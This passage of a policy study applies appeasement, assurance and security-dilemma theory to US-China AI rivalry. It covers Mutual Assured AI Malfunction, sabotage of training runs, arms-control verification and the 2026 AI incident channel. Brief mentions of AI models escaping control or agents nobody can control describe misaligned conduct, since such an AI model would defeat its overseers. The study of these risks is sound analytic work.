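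A minister did not have to choose among the three explanations. If he was unsure about Hitler, he could see Munich as good policy either way, because it would bring peace if Hitler's aims were limited and give Britain an extra year to prepare if they were not. But the extra year would be an advantage only if it helped Britain more than it helped Germany. Oliver Stanley, the trade minister, asked what Britain's position would be if it gave up Czechoslovakia and had to fight a year later anyway. According to Murray, he asked so late that the chiefs of staff never finished studying the question and the cabinet never discussed it.

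### What Hitler learned at Munich

Munich may also have persuaded Hitler that Britain would not fight. On 22 August 1939, ten days before he invaded Poland, he told his commanding generals, "Our enemies are little worms. I saw them in Munich" (*Address to the commanding generals, on the decision to attack Poland*). *Hitler's Speech to the Commanders in Chief* has "small fry" instead of "little worms". In a more lurid version, *The Obersalzberg Speech*, Hitler names Chamberlain and the French premier, Daladier, and adds that they would be too cowardly to attack. According to an archive note to *Translation of Hitler's Obersalzberg Speech*, the Nuremberg tribunal considered this version unreliable and did not use it.

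Even the better text of Hitler's speech has only two sentences about the "worms", and he spent much longer on his enemies' weapons. He said that Britain could send at most three divisions to the continent, had only 150 anti-aircraft guns and would not have a much stronger navy before 1941 or 1942. He also said that France's artillery was out of date and that a blockade would fail because Germany could get supplies from the east. He argued that it was better to fight now because all this could change in two or three years.

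This fits Press's finding that German leaders believed British and French threats while the military balance favoured the Allies, and dismissed them once it favoured Germany. German officers also reasoned this way in 1938. Murray quotes a naval memorandum from that July which said that Germany would lose a war against Britain and France.

The speech is not a neutral record of what Hitler believed, though. He opened by telling the generals that he wanted to strengthen their confidence, and figures about guns were more likely to reassure them than his impressions of two politicians. He also recalled the Rhineland as his most dangerous step and said he would have been "stoned" had it failed. He had repeatedly gambled, correctly, that the Allies would hold back, and this very likely affected his next guess.

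Hitler also admitted to his generals that attacking Poland was a great risk. Three days later he postponed the invasion, after Britain signed a formal alliance with Poland and Italy said it was not ready to fight. British commitments still influenced him, but not enough to stop him from invading.

The 1930s cannot settle the dispute over reputation, because Munich changed the balance of power as well as Britain's record. If Press is right, British threats were less believable in 1939 partly because Germany had gained Czech arms and no longer faced a Czech army. His critics would add that Hitler's contempt made those threats even less believable. On either view, Britain's threat to fight for Poland was weaker than a threat to fight for Czechoslovakia would have been.

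### What follows from one failure

The case strongly supports the claim that concessions do not satisfy a greedy state. Hitler wanted war with Poland, not another settlement like Munich. He told his generals that his only worry was that somebody would propose mediation at the last minute.

British appeasement also supports the claim that concessions meant to reassure a rival do more harm when they transfer power. The Anglo-German Naval Agreement of 1935 was a poor bargain, but Britain could still outbuild the German fleet. The Munich Agreement of 1938 gave Germany the mountains that protected Czechoslovakia's border, and Britain could not return them.

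The case cannot show how often rivals resemble Hitler. People remember it because it ended in a world war, whereas a concession that satisfies a rival leaves little to remember. A government that relied on famous failures would therefore greatly overestimate the share of greedy states.

It is also uncertain whether firmness would have worked in 1938, and people who say it would have may mean either of two things. One is that the Allies would have won a war, and the evidence for this is fairly good. Ragsdale estimates that Czechoslovakia, France and the Soviet Union could together have raised forces six or seven times as large as Germany's. But Soviet troops would have had to cross Poland or Romania, and France planned to stay largely on the defensive. Murray is confident that Germany was too weak for a major war, but he still thinks nobody can predict how events would have unfolded.

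The other possibility is that Hitler would have backed down without a war. At the end of September, after the Czechs mobilised and Britain readied its fleet, he did drop his plan to invade. But he dropped it in exchange for most of what he had demanded, so the episode does not show what he would have done if offered nothing. German officers were plotting to overthrow him if he ordered an attack, but nobody knows whether they would have acted. Jeffrey Record, a specialist on American uses of force, attributes the belief that the democracies could easily have stopped Hitler to hindsight.

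### The Munich analogy in Vietnam

Record also judges that no historical event has influenced American decisions to use force since 1945 more than appeasement. In *Analogies at War* (1992), the political scientist Yuen Foong Khong studied the American decisions of 1965 to bomb North Vietnam and send ground troops to the South, to find out whether officials used historical analogies only to justify decisions they had already made. He concluded from records of their private discussions that analogies also shaped the decisions, by influencing how officials judged what kind of conflict this was, how much was at stake and which options were likely to succeed.

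At a White House meeting in July 1965, Henry Cabot Lodge, about to return to Saigon as ambassador, compared staying out of Vietnam with the democracies' passivity at Munich. A week later President Johnson announced that he was raising American forces there from 75,000 to 125,000. He told reporters that the lesson of Munich was that success only feeds an aggressor's appetite. Khong found that the Korean War influenced the choice of military options even more than Munich did, but Munich made withdrawal look like the first step towards a larger war.

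The comparison rested on an assumption about what the rival wanted, which was the most important question. North Vietnam's leaders were determined to rule the whole of Vietnam and willing to accept enormous losses for it. They were not trying to conquer Asia, and they were not simply agents of China. Four years after they won, Vietnam and China were at war. George Ball, the under secretary of state, warned in 1965 that the United States might be repeating France's defeat in Vietnam, but he did not persuade his colleagues.

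Khong traced such mistakes to ordinary habits of thought. People choose a precedent because it resembles the present on the surface, then interpret new information to fit it. E-International Relations' *A Reassessment of the Munich Agreement* quotes him calling the proper use of analogies in foreign policy "difficult, though not impossible". StrategyPage's *Book Review* of George Peden's *Churchill, Chamberlain and Appeasement* adds a case besides Vietnam, Britain's disastrous attack on Egypt over the Suez Canal in 1956, when leaders again cast themselves as Churchill and their opponent as Hitler.

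### The analogy and AI policy towards China

Anyone who calls restraint in AI "appeasement" makes the same assumption about China that Johnson made about North Vietnam. Ferguson (2026), a critic of British policy in the 1930s, does not make that assumption. In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, he calls for a détente between the United States and China based on AI arms control, and takes his parallels from the Cold War. He is mainly concerned with what a frightened rival might do. He argues that China has good reason to feel insecure because it trails in advanced chips and models, and that it might move against Taiwan before the American lead grows.

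His proposal also differs from Munich in form, because arms control would bind both countries, while at Munich all the territory went to Germany. That difference would disappear if China could break the agreement unnoticed, or if the United States got China to sign by handing over something it could not take back, such as the weights of a leading model.

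## Why a deterrent threat also needs a credible promise

A government that finds appeasement too dangerous may turn to threats, but a threat needs a credible promise not to punish a rival that complies. Scholars of coercion call this promise an assurance. In Schelling's example, a man says, "One more step and I shoot." His threat deters the listener only if the listener also believes he will be safe if he stops. If he expects to be shot either way, he may do better to rush the gunman.

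An assurance, the promise attached to a threat, is narrower than reassurance. The Toda Peace Institute's *Reassurance on the Korean Peninsula*, by the political scientist Reid Pauly, sums up an assurance as "if you comply, I will not harm you" and reassurance as "I mean you no harm." An openly hostile state can offer an assurance without offering reassurance. But a rival that thinks the state wants to destroy it will doubt both, so some reassurance is part of deterrence as well as an alternative to it.

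Schelling thought the promise that accompanies a threat is easier to believe when the threat is meant to keep a rival from acting, because each day that the rival stays put and nobody shoots confirms it. He called threats meant to make a rival do something, such as move back a mile, "compellence." That demand includes a promise not to ask for a second mile, which the rival cannot test until it has moved. Schelling added that a demand to stop something already under way has much the same problem.

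### What makes compliance worthwhile

Suppose a state threatens to punish its rival for building a certain weapon. If the rival builds it anyway, it has a 0.8 chance of suffering a punishment that costs it 8, and otherwise it gains 5. Defiance is therefore worth 0.8 × (−8) + 0.2 × 5 = −5.4. Compliance costs nothing if the threatener keeps its promise. If the threatener strikes anyway, the rival loses 10, because without the weapon it is easier to hurt. Let q be the probability that the threatener keeps its promise. The rival complies if

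−10(1 − q) ≥ −5.4, or q ≥ 0.46.

| | Chance of punishment for defiance | Value of defiance | Lowest q at which the rival complies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original threat | 0.8 | −5.4 | 0.46 |
| Stronger threatener | 0.95 | −7.35 | 0.27 |
| Threatener that often misses defiance | 0.4 | −0.2 | 0.98 |

A stronger threatener needs less trust to get its rival to comply, but the rival may also trust it less because of its strength. If the extra power lowers the rival's estimate of the chance that the promise will be kept from 0.6 to 0.2, a rival that complied before will now defy the threat. Schelling noted that a rival that expects an attack anyway has more reason to do what the threat was meant to prevent, and to do it faster.

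### How power weakens a promise

Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro, in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* (2021), explain why power makes a state's threats more credible but its promises less credible. A state that would win a war easily is more willing to punish defiance, but also more willing to make another demand once the first is met. In the paper's Korean War example, when American forces crossed into North Korea in October 1950, Mao concluded that the United States would fight China whatever he did, and he dismissed its later promises of restraint.

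The researchers tested the argument on a representative sample of 1,028 Americans in 2018. Respondents imagined advising their government in 2025, when China was demanding sovereignty over the Senkaku Islands, which Japan administers. The researchers varied which country was militarily superior in the region and whether China had kept an earlier agreement with Vietnam over another group of islands or pressed Vietnam for more.

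On a five-point scale, Chinese superiority raised belief in China's threat by about 0.4 points and lowered belief in its promise by about 0.2, and on balance it made respondents less willing to resist. A record of restraint raised belief in the promise by about 0.3 points without lowering belief in the threat, and it made respondents about 13 percent less willing to resist. The respondents were members of the public, though, and the typical one thought China was as likely as not to carry out its threat, so there was plenty of room for power to make the threat more believable. A state whose threats everyone already believes would gain less from extra power and might lose more.

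The steps a state takes to make its threat credible also make its promise less credible, a trade-off that Pauly (2025) calls the assurance dilemma in *The Art of Coercion*. He reports that American threats have succeeded only 18 to 31 percent of the time, depending on how scholars count. He traces the doubts of threatened states to three sources.

If the threatener wants several things, its target may doubt that meeting one demand will prevent punishment. Iraq destroyed its banned weapons programmes after the 1991 Gulf War but never fully disclosed them. During the 1990s its leaders came to believe that the sanctions would continue however much they complied. Saddam Hussein told his advisers that they could have "sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without inspectors", and he chose defiance. Pauly recommends tying each punishment to a separate demand, so that a partial concession brings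 some relief.

A state may also face threats from several rivals. Iran had to consider whether Israel would attack even if Iran satisfied the United States, and in Pauly's account it negotiated seriously only after the Israeli threat had receded. Suppose the state in the example faces two rivals, each with a 0.7 chance of leaving it alone if it complies. If the rivals decide independently, the chance that both leave it alone is 0.49, which is barely high enough for the state to comply. With three such rivals, the chance falls to 0.34, and the state defies them.

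A concession may expose secrets that invite further threats. In 2003 Muammar Qaddafi feared that the United States and Britain would disarm Libya and then attack it. They shared their intelligence on his nuclear purchases with Libya to show that a confession would tell them little new. He gave up his nuclear programme, but eight years later American and British air power helped to topple him. Iran still accepted limits on its own programme in 2015, so one broken promise does not make all later ones worthless.

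### When the promise matters most

Many disputes need no elaborate assurance. In *Threats and Assurances in Crisis Bargaining*, Kydd and McManus (2017) point out that each side usually prefers a range of settlements to war. Threats help a state get a better settlement within that range. Assurances are necessary only when war would follow without them, either because the two sides value compromise too little or because power is shifting.

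One of Kydd and McManus's cases is the Sudetenland crisis, in which Czechoslovakia lost its fortifications and was left dependent on Hitler's false assurance that he would demand nothing more. In their model, leaders who break a public assurance suffer politically at home, but a dictator such as Hitler had little reason to fear that.

The expense of deterrence can also make compliance less attractive. *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy* (Fearon, 2018) models two states that choose how much to arm and whether to attack. Arms bought for deterrence make the status quo worth less to both states, and a state with less to lose from ending the peace is harder to deter.

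An example with invented numbers shows the feedback. Two equal states each get 50 a year from the status quo, before paying for arms. A state that attacks has an even chance of taking all 100 and never needing arms again, but the war does damage worth 10 a year, so attacking is worth 40 on average. If each state spends 5 a year on arms, peace is worth 45 and both keep it. If each spends 12, peace is worth only 38 and both would rather attack, although the balance of forces is the same. If they respond by buying more arms, peace becomes worth even less. An agreement to spend less could therefore strengthen deterrence, as long as it did not make an attack more likely to succeed.

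### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

The most widely discussed plan for deterrence in AI relies on threats of sabotage. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age. If one state tries to dominate through AI, its rivals disable the project before it succeeds, because the state might gain a decisive advantage over them or lose control of its system and endanger everyone. Hendrycks and colleagues think the United States and China are already close to this situation, because AI projects are easier to sabotage than to protect.

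The attacks would form a ladder that starts with spying on AI developers. The next rung is covert sabotage, in which hackers or blackmailed employees spoil the training data or degrade a training run. Open cyberattacks on data centres and the power plants that supply them come next, followed by physical attacks on the same targets and finally threats against things unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues hope that better cyberweapons would make physical attacks unnecessary.

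The plan also includes something like an assurance. States would distinguish destabilising projects from acceptable ones and spare data centres that only run consumer services. They could use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections, so they would not have to rely on spying alone to judge a rival. AI systems might carry out some inspections and report only whether a site was building forbidden models. Hendrycks and colleagues also want data centres far from cities and an escalation ladder that both sides understand. They mention a joint off-switch, which somewhat resembles the agreed destruction of compute.

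This assurance is much less developed than the threat, and Pauly's work suggests it would be weak in two ways. Any rival that considers a project an unacceptable risk may attack it, so satisfying China would not protect an American project from Russia. A state could also use the danger of superintelligence as an excuse to hold back an economic competitor that was within the limits.

Covert sabotage makes the problem worse. Schelling's deterrent promise becomes more believable as time passes without a shot. But Hendrycks and colleagues note that training runs often have unpredictable results even without interference, which helps to hide an attack. A state that had held back might not know whether its training run failed because of a bug or because a rival broke its promise.

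### The dispute over MAIM

Critics object that nobody knows what would trigger an attack. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, written for the research organisation RAND, Mazarr expects superintelligence to emerge through many small steps, at different speeds in different fields, with no obvious point at which to strike. A state could keep adding compute gradually without ever giving its rival a clear reason to attack.

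Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* reviews the arguments on both sides, drawing on a reply to critics by Hendrycks and Adam Khoja. One answer to the critics is that vague threats can deter. NATO has no exact rule about what a Russian aircraft must do before an allied country shoots it down, yet Russia is probably more cautious than it would be if there were no risk of a response. Another is that a rival can show where its limits are by starting with small attacks. Both answers support the threat more than the promise. If a state doesn't know where the line is, it also doesn't know how much restraint would keep it safe.

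A second objection comes from Mazarr, who doubts that intelligence on a rival's progress could ever be good enough to justify starting a war. Delaney replies that China has capable spies and that American AI projects are probably not secure enough to keep them out, though he accepts that a sudden breakthrough could surprise China. The earlier table shows how poor intelligence weakens deterrence. If the threatener catches defiance only 40 percent of the time, a rival will comply only if it is 98 percent sure that doing so will keep it safe. A threatener with poor intelligence is also more likely to attack a compliant state by mistake.

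Mazarr's most serious objection is that MAIM gives both states reason to rush. A state that reached superintelligence before its rival struck could probably block the attack, so the rival has to act early, perhaps on ambiguous evidence. Knowing this, the first state has reason to hurry and hide its work. Delaney answers that China would probably begin with cyberattacks and small acts of sabotage, which would leave time to negotiate. That is plausible if the decisive stage of AI development takes many months, but much less so if it takes weeks.

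Hendrycks and colleagues compare their plan, MAIM, to the 1972 treaty in which the superpowers limited their missile defences so that each stayed vulnerable to the other. The comparison leaves out another part of the nuclear balance. As Mazarr points out, each superpower also kept weapons that could survive a first strike, so neither had to fire early. Under MAIM, an AI project is vulnerable while it is being built and may be safe from attack once it succeeds, so waiting is dangerous for both sides.

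The two sides also disagree about whether states should protect their data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to agree not to bury them, since even a rumour of a buried site could alarm a rival. They also argue that burying them would fail. Construction would take three to five times as long and could cost several hundred billion dollars in total. A rival could sabotage the site before it opened, and insiders and hackers could still get in afterwards. Critics answer that a state might also spread its training over many places. Mazarr doubts that either country could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other without nuclear weapons.

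Delaney estimates a 70 percent chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless. If China did expect this, he gives a 60 percent chance that it would carry out attacks serious enough to delay American AI by at least six months. If it carried out those attacks, he gives a 60 percent chance that the United States would back down. The chance of all three happening is about 25 percent. These figures are one researcher's judgment, but they show that an outcome can be unlikely even when each step toward it is likely. Delaney also expects that China would have to limit its own AI development, because the United States would probably retaliate if China sabotaged American projects while racing ahead with its own.

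### Promising not to attack

In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Karl Mueller groups the other ways to prevent sabotage into three approaches. A state can protect its projects so that an attack would probably fail, threaten to retaliate, or make peace more rewarding through transparency or shared technology. Retaliation is least useful against covert attacks, because the victim may not know whom to punish.

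Mazarr proposes that the United States and China formally pledge not to attack each other's AI projects. He accepts that there is too little trust for the pledges to work alone, so he also proposes that each country gather better intelligence, keep up in AI development, and harden, hide and disperse its infrastructure.

His plan depends on AI power growing gradually. If it does, a hardened project poses no sudden threat, and neither country gives up much by promising not to attack the other's project. But if a sudden jump is possible, a state planning to dominate would also build a hidden and well-defended project, and its rival would already have promised not to attack it.

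The weaker state would have to pledge not to attack, but the leader would also have to promise not to use a decisive advantage against its rival. Once the leader had that advantage, the usual penalties for breaking a promise would do little to restrain it. Delaney suggests that the United States could write a rule into its AI systems' specifications requiring them to refuse to help overthrow foreign governments and to block any attempt to build a successor without the same rule. He doubts that the United States would accept such a strict limit. China would also need some way to confirm that the rule was in the systems the United States actually used.

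## Which AI concessions reassure without giving up strength

A state that gives up the means to dominate a rival usually also gives up some of the means to protect itself. Theorists have long known that one way to avoid this is to give up only what is useful for attack. This works best when attack and defence need different weapons and defence is at least as effective as attack.

The naval agreements of 1922 came close to reassuring Japan and the United States without weakening either country's defenses. Japan accepted a fleet three-fifths the size of the American one, and the United States agreed not to fortify its islands in the western Pacific. Japan's fleet was then too small to win far from home, and without protected bases the American fleet would have struggled to attack Japan. But the agreements also left the Philippines, then held by the United States, exposed.

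### Jervis's four worlds

In his 1978 article, Jervis sorted periods of history by whether their weapons gave offence the advantage and whether observers could tell offensive forces from defensive ones. Offence has the advantage when it is easier to destroy the other side's army and take its territory than to protect one's own.

| | Offence has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
|---|---|---|
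| **Forces look alike** | Doubly dangerous: a state can protect itself only by threatening others, and striking first pays (Europe in 1914, as its leaders saw it) | States still alarm one another, but two security seekers can both be fairly safe (most of history) |
| **Forces look different** | A peaceful state can show that it is peaceful, but aggression may succeed (missile submarines that are easy to hunt) | Doubly stable: peaceful states can recognise each other, and attacks fail (missile submarines that nobody can find) |

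When offensive weapons can be told apart from defensive ones, an aggressor has to buy offensive weapons before it attacks, which warns its neighbours. The obvious agreement for peaceful states is then to ban those weapons. Missile submarines, for example, are bad at destroying each other, so either side can build more without threatening the other's ability to retaliate. Land-based missiles, by contrast, are a threat because they can destroy the other side's missiles on the ground.

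Few weapons are purely defensive. Forts come close because they cannot move, but they can still help a country put pressure on others. In 1936 the German foreign minister predicted that central European countries would change their policies once German forts kept France out of Germany. Egypt relied on anti-aircraft missiles to cover its troops when it attacked Israel in 1973.

Glaser (1997) adds in *The Security Dilemma Revisited* that a state may want offensive weapons even if it seeks only security. Offence may be much more effective than defence, or the state may have promised to protect distant allies. It may also need to retake land lost early in a war, or hope to deter war by threatening to counterattack. A security seeker facing a greedy rival may even want to expand to be safe, which gives it the preferences of the prisoner's dilemma.

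Glaser's later theory treats a state's information about its rival's motives as a separate influence on its choices. It also holds that a weaker state can defend itself against a stronger one when defence has the advantage, as it does when the two are far apart or have capable nuclear forces (George Washington University, 2012). By that reasoning, China could be secure despite an American lead in AI, provided that AI did not undermine China's nuclear deterrent.

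### Montgomery's objection

Defensive realists such as Jervis and Glaser think states can often become safer through restraint. In *Breaking out of the Security Dilemma*, Montgomery (2006) argues that these realists underestimate how much a state exposes itself when it tries to prove its motives. In his view, reassurance is no easier even when offensive and defensive weapons can be told apart and defense has the advantage.

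Suppose, for example, that each of two states can afford 100 units of forces, and everyone can tell offensive units from defensive ones.

- **Offence has the advantage:** 100 units of defence stop only 50 units of attack. A state that buys only defence is unsafe, so security seekers buy offensive forces too.
- **Defence has the advantage:** 100 units of defence stop 200 units of attack. Attacks on a prepared rival fail, so greedy states also buy mainly defence, and buying it proves little. A security seeker would have to make very large cuts to stand out.
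- **The two are evenly matched:** 100 units of defence stop 100 units of attack. A security seeker can rely on defence alone. A greedy state still wants offensive forces, because it could defeat a rival that spent slightly less on defence.

Montgomery concludes that states can reveal their motives safely only in the last case. His examples are the Anglo-German naval race, Khrushchev's troop cuts and Gorbachev's arms policies.

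His objection matters less where defence has the advantage, because a state that can stop any attack has less need to know what its rival wants. States badly need reassurance where offence has the advantage, but offering it is also most dangerous there, so his objection matters most in that case. His argument covers only military posture, which leaves room for other evidence of intentions, such as the domestic reforms that Gorbachev began before his arms treaties.

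### Which world is AI in?

Offensive and defensive AI mostly look alike. A model that finds flaws in software can help a defender repair them or help an attacker break in. A foreign inspector who saw the model's weights or the data centre where it ran would not learn which use its owner intended.

It is less clear whether offence has the advantage, and the answer may differ by use. In cybersecurity, a defender that gets a new model first can repair its systems before others attack them, but an attacker may need only one unfixed flaw. If superintelligence would give its owner a decisive advantage, the situation would be very close to Jervis's doubly dangerous world, because a rival could not protect itself with a somewhat weaker system. It would have to build its own superintelligence or sabotage the other project early.

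If AI improves gradually and rivals stay close behind, the situation is more like the one Jervis thought most common in history, in which states alarm each other but can still be reasonably safe. Which of these situations applies to AI therefore depends on whether it can give one side a decisive advantage, which is disputed.

Leaders can also misjudge whether attack or defence has the advantage. In 1914 trenches and machine guns favoured defence, but Europe's leaders thought a quick attack would win and acted on that belief.

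### Telling military AI from civilian AI

Arms control also requires states to distinguish military technology from the civilian technology they do not want to limit. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, studied how this requirement affects agreements, using 24 technologies that states have used to arm themselves. They counted some technologies separately in different periods, for a total of 29 cases.

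They rated each technology on distinguishability and integration. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian uses. It depends on what the technology looks like, how states develop and deploy it, and how quickly they can convert it from one use to the other. Integration is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. States need closer monitoring when distinguishability is low, but high integration makes inspectors more likely to learn secrets unrelated to the agreement.

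| | Military and civilian uses are easy to tell apart | They are hard to tell apart |
|---|---|---|
| **Few uses** | Long-range missiles since 1970: agreements with varied monitoring | Nuclear technology: agreements with intrusive inspections |
| **Many uses** | Warships and aircraft: agreements with limited inspections or none | Cyberweapons, satellites since 1970, drones since 2006: no agreements |

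Soviet missiles became easier to tell apart from space rockets between 1964 and the early 1970s. When the United States proposed a freeze on ballistic missiles in 1964, the Soviet Union used the same boosters and launch sites for missiles and space rockets. American negotiators therefore wanted to inspect both, and the Soviet Union refused. By the early 1970s, the missiles were in underground silos, while space rockets were larger and took off from well-known sites. The United States stopped demanding inspections, and the two countries agreed to limit their missiles.

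As spacecraft became more manoeuvrable, they became harder to distinguish from weapons, because a craft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also sabotage it. The Soviet Union wanted a ban on anti-satellite weapons to cover the American space shuttle, which the United States considered civilian. The Reagan administration told Congress in 1984 that the inspections needed to verify a ban could disclose too much sensitive information. Three rounds of talks between 1978 and 1989 failed.

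Vaynman and Volpe call the combination of low distinguishability and high integration a "dead zone" for arms control, and they expect military AI to fall into it. An AI system's purpose may be visible only in its software, and governments will hesitate to show foreigners software that also runs in many other military and commercial systems.

This is a forecast, because AI was not one of the cases studied. The study also left out technologies that only support or improve other weapons, which describes much of military AI. The dead zone contains only five cases, including motor vehicles, which governments do not seem to have seriously considered limiting, and biological weapons, which states banned without a way to verify the ban. The evidence suggests that agreements on military AI will be difficult, but it is too limited to show that they are impossible.

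### Where AI is easier to limit

Some parts of AI are better suited to reassuring concessions than AI as a whole. Training the most capable models takes very large data centres, which are few and hard to hide. The same is true of nuclear plants, and the purpose of both is hard to judge from outside. States accepted nuclear inspections partly because the plants were isolated from the rest of their armed forces. West Germany worried in the 1960s that inspectors would steal industrial secrets, but it also saw that inspections would show Moscow it was not secretly building a bomb, which would give the Soviet Union less reason to attack. Data centres are less isolated, because one site may serve banks, hospitals and an army.

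A limit on the size of all training runs would cover both military and civilian models, so no one would need to tell them apart. But each state would also lose the civilian benefits of larger models.

States can also agree to limit what they do with AI instead of what AI they own. Vaynman and Volpe suggest this for technologies in the dead zone, since the effects of an action are often easier to observe than a capability. They accept that a state could then respond to a violation only after the damage was done. That delay may be tolerable for a single cyberattack, but a late response would be little use against a rival that had already gained a decisive advantage.

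Nuclear command is a narrow use of AI, so a state could limit that use and lose few of AI's other benefits. But the limit would be hard to verify because nuclear command systems are among a state's most closely guarded secrets.

### Six possible concessions

A good concession would reveal a lot about the sender's intentions and give a greedy rival little it could use. The ratings below are judgments based on the arguments so far.

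| Concession | What the sender gives up | What it reveals | What a greedy rival could do with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharing safety research | Little, unless the methods also make models more useful | Little, because a greedy state also wants to prevent accidents abroad | Build powerful systems with less risk to itself |
| Keeping AI out of nuclear launch decisions | Perhaps some speed in a crisis | Little, because few leaders want a machine to decide | Secretly break its own promise, probably for a small gain |
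| Opening a channel for AI incidents | Almost nothing | Almost nothing until somebody uses it | Send false reports, or study how the other side reacts |
| Declaring large data centres | Secrecy, and some protection from sabotage | A good deal, if foreigners could discover an undeclared site | Choose targets from the list |
| Relaxing chip controls | Part of a lead in compute, in return for sales revenue | Something, though a greedy state might also sell for the money | Train stronger models, including military ones |
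| Pausing large training runs | Time | A great deal, if the sender is ahead and could have continued | Keep training and catch up |

Sharing safety research can make racing more attractive. A government that values victory highly may hold back only because it doubts it could control its system, and shared research could remove that doubt. The research would still make a disaster less likely if both sides were going to race anyway. The safest research to share is therefore the kind that helps states notice dangerous behaviour in a model without making the model more capable.

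Declaring data centres provides more evidence of intentions relative to its risk. Suppose declaring every large site harms a security seeker by 1 unit, because saboteurs can use the list, and a greedy state by 6, because it exposes a secret project. If the rival's trust benefits the security seeker by 2 units and the greedy state by 5, only the security seeker will declare its sites. This assumes the rival can find omissions, since otherwise a greedy state would leave its secret project off the list.

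A training pause can be stronger evidence, but only if the other side believes the side that pauses could have continued. A laboratory that lacks chips, or has lost control of a model, would have to stop anyway. A pause by the leader is more convincing than one by a state far behind, because the leader gives up a better chance of winning. But the leader also has the most to lose if its rival keeps training.

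Relaxing chip controls is the riskiest way for the United States to reassure China. It would address China's fear that Washington wants to keep it permanently behind, but a greedy China would still have the chips afterward. The same number of chips would help a rival less if it already had plenty than if its progress depended on them.

### What the United States and China have agreed

The United States and China held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and agreed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States had already adopted a similar policy in 2022, and neither country seemed to want a machine to make that decision. The agreement included no inspections and left open how far AI could shape the warnings and advice that leaders receive before they decide.

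Xi met Donald Trump in May 2026 and again in September. Before the second summit, the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, met the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, in New York on 20 September. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported that they discussed AI as well as trade. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reported that the American side proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security.

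During Xi's state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September, the United States and China agreed to set up a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel to communicate about AI incidents. The White House called the talks the Super Intelligence Dialogue and announced that both sides would use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". Xinhua, China's state news agency, kept the older term in *Urgent* (2026). The governments scheduled the next exchange for November 2026.

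Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that some people compared the channel to the Cold War "red telephone", and that it was unclear which incidents would justify using it or what each side would have to report. Bessent said later talks could cover subjects including protocols for AI agents that nobody can control and for the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state groups, according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026). These dangers threaten both countries, and even a greedy state would want protection from them.

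The governments disagree about where the talks should lead. Stan reported that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said the talks must not "drift toward global governance". Guo Jiakun, a spokesman for China's foreign ministry, wanted the United Nations to have a central role. Neither position is much evidence of a government's intentions, because a country that is ahead in AI has reason to oppose rules that might slow it down, and a country that is behind has reason to favour them, whether or not either wants to dominate.

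On 8 September, two weeks before the state visit, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Chinese officials had defended distillation in July as a standard technique, according to Reuters. A frightened state that was behind would have as much reason to copy its rival's models as a greedy one, so the accusation is weak evidence of what China wants. But it gives American officials a reason to worry about concessions that would increase China's access to American models.

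On 16 October, three weeks after the summit, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some used in models, agents and computing clusters. Its commerce ministry said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse. American officials could interpret the controls as responsible caution, protection for China's industry or a response to American chip controls. Chinese officials are similarly unsure whether the chip controls are meant to slow China's military or its whole economy.

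Neither the 2024 statement nor the arrangements of September 2026 required a sacrifice that a greedy state would have refused. They may still be useful, because a communication channel can stop one side from mistaking an accident for an attack, whatever the two sides think of each other's motives. But the September agreement would give a Chinese official little reason to become more trusting when weighed against Trump's remark, cited by Berkowitz, that beating China is the main thing that matters in the AI race.

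The channel could provide better evidence once governments used it. A government that promptly reported that one of its models had escaped control would embarrass itself and reveal something about its most advanced work. A state with a secret project would have much more to lose from such a report.

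## Detecting whether a rival keeps to its side

A government with a secret AI project is unlikely to report it through an incident channel, so its rival needs another way to find out. Verification, which means checking whether a state is keeping an agreement, can partly replace trust because it limits how long a rival can exploit a state undetected.

Detecting defection early lowers the trust threshold. In the earlier illustration where exploitation is decisive, the restrained state ended up with −10 if its rival defected, so it needed to be 92 percent sure that the rival would show restraint. Suppose it now has a 90 percent chance of catching a defector early enough to end up with 1 instead. Its average payoff from misplaced trust rises to 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−10) = −0.1, and the threshold falls to 68 percent.

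Verification can also give a greedy state a reason to comply. With the payoffs used earlier, it gets 2 from exploiting its rival, 1 from joint restraint and 0 if both defect. If getting caught leads to mutual defection, its expected payoff from cheating is 2(1 − d), where d is the chance of detection. When d exceeds one half, a greedy state does better by complying, so its rival no longer needs to know whether it is greedy. This assumes that the rival detects cheating early enough to respond, which depends on the breakout time.

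### The price of inspection

States seldom agree to inspections, even though they are useful. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that this is because inspections that show whether a state is complying often also show how to attack it.

In their model, one state may secretly invest in arms while the other watches. Each attempt costs k and succeeds with probability λ, and success becomes obvious at once. The watcher notices an attempt that has not yet succeeded with probability τ. Let G be what the first state gains by arming successfully rather than being punished, and B the benefit of the deal, which it loses if the watcher finds out. Leaving out the discount for delay, it complies if

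(λ + τ(1 − λ))B ≥ λG − k

Suppose λ is 0.1, k is 1 and B is 20. If G is 100, the watcher has to notice at least 39 percent of attempts. If a more decisive weapon raises G to 200, the watcher has to notice at least 94 percent.

Suppose that any inspection able to notice more than 60 percent of cheating would also reveal so much about the first state's defences that the watcher would rather attack than keep the deal. Inspections that notice between 39 and 60 percent would then suit both sides in the first case, but no level of inspection would in the second. Coe and Vaynman call this tension between detecting cheating and protecting defences the transparency–security trade-off.

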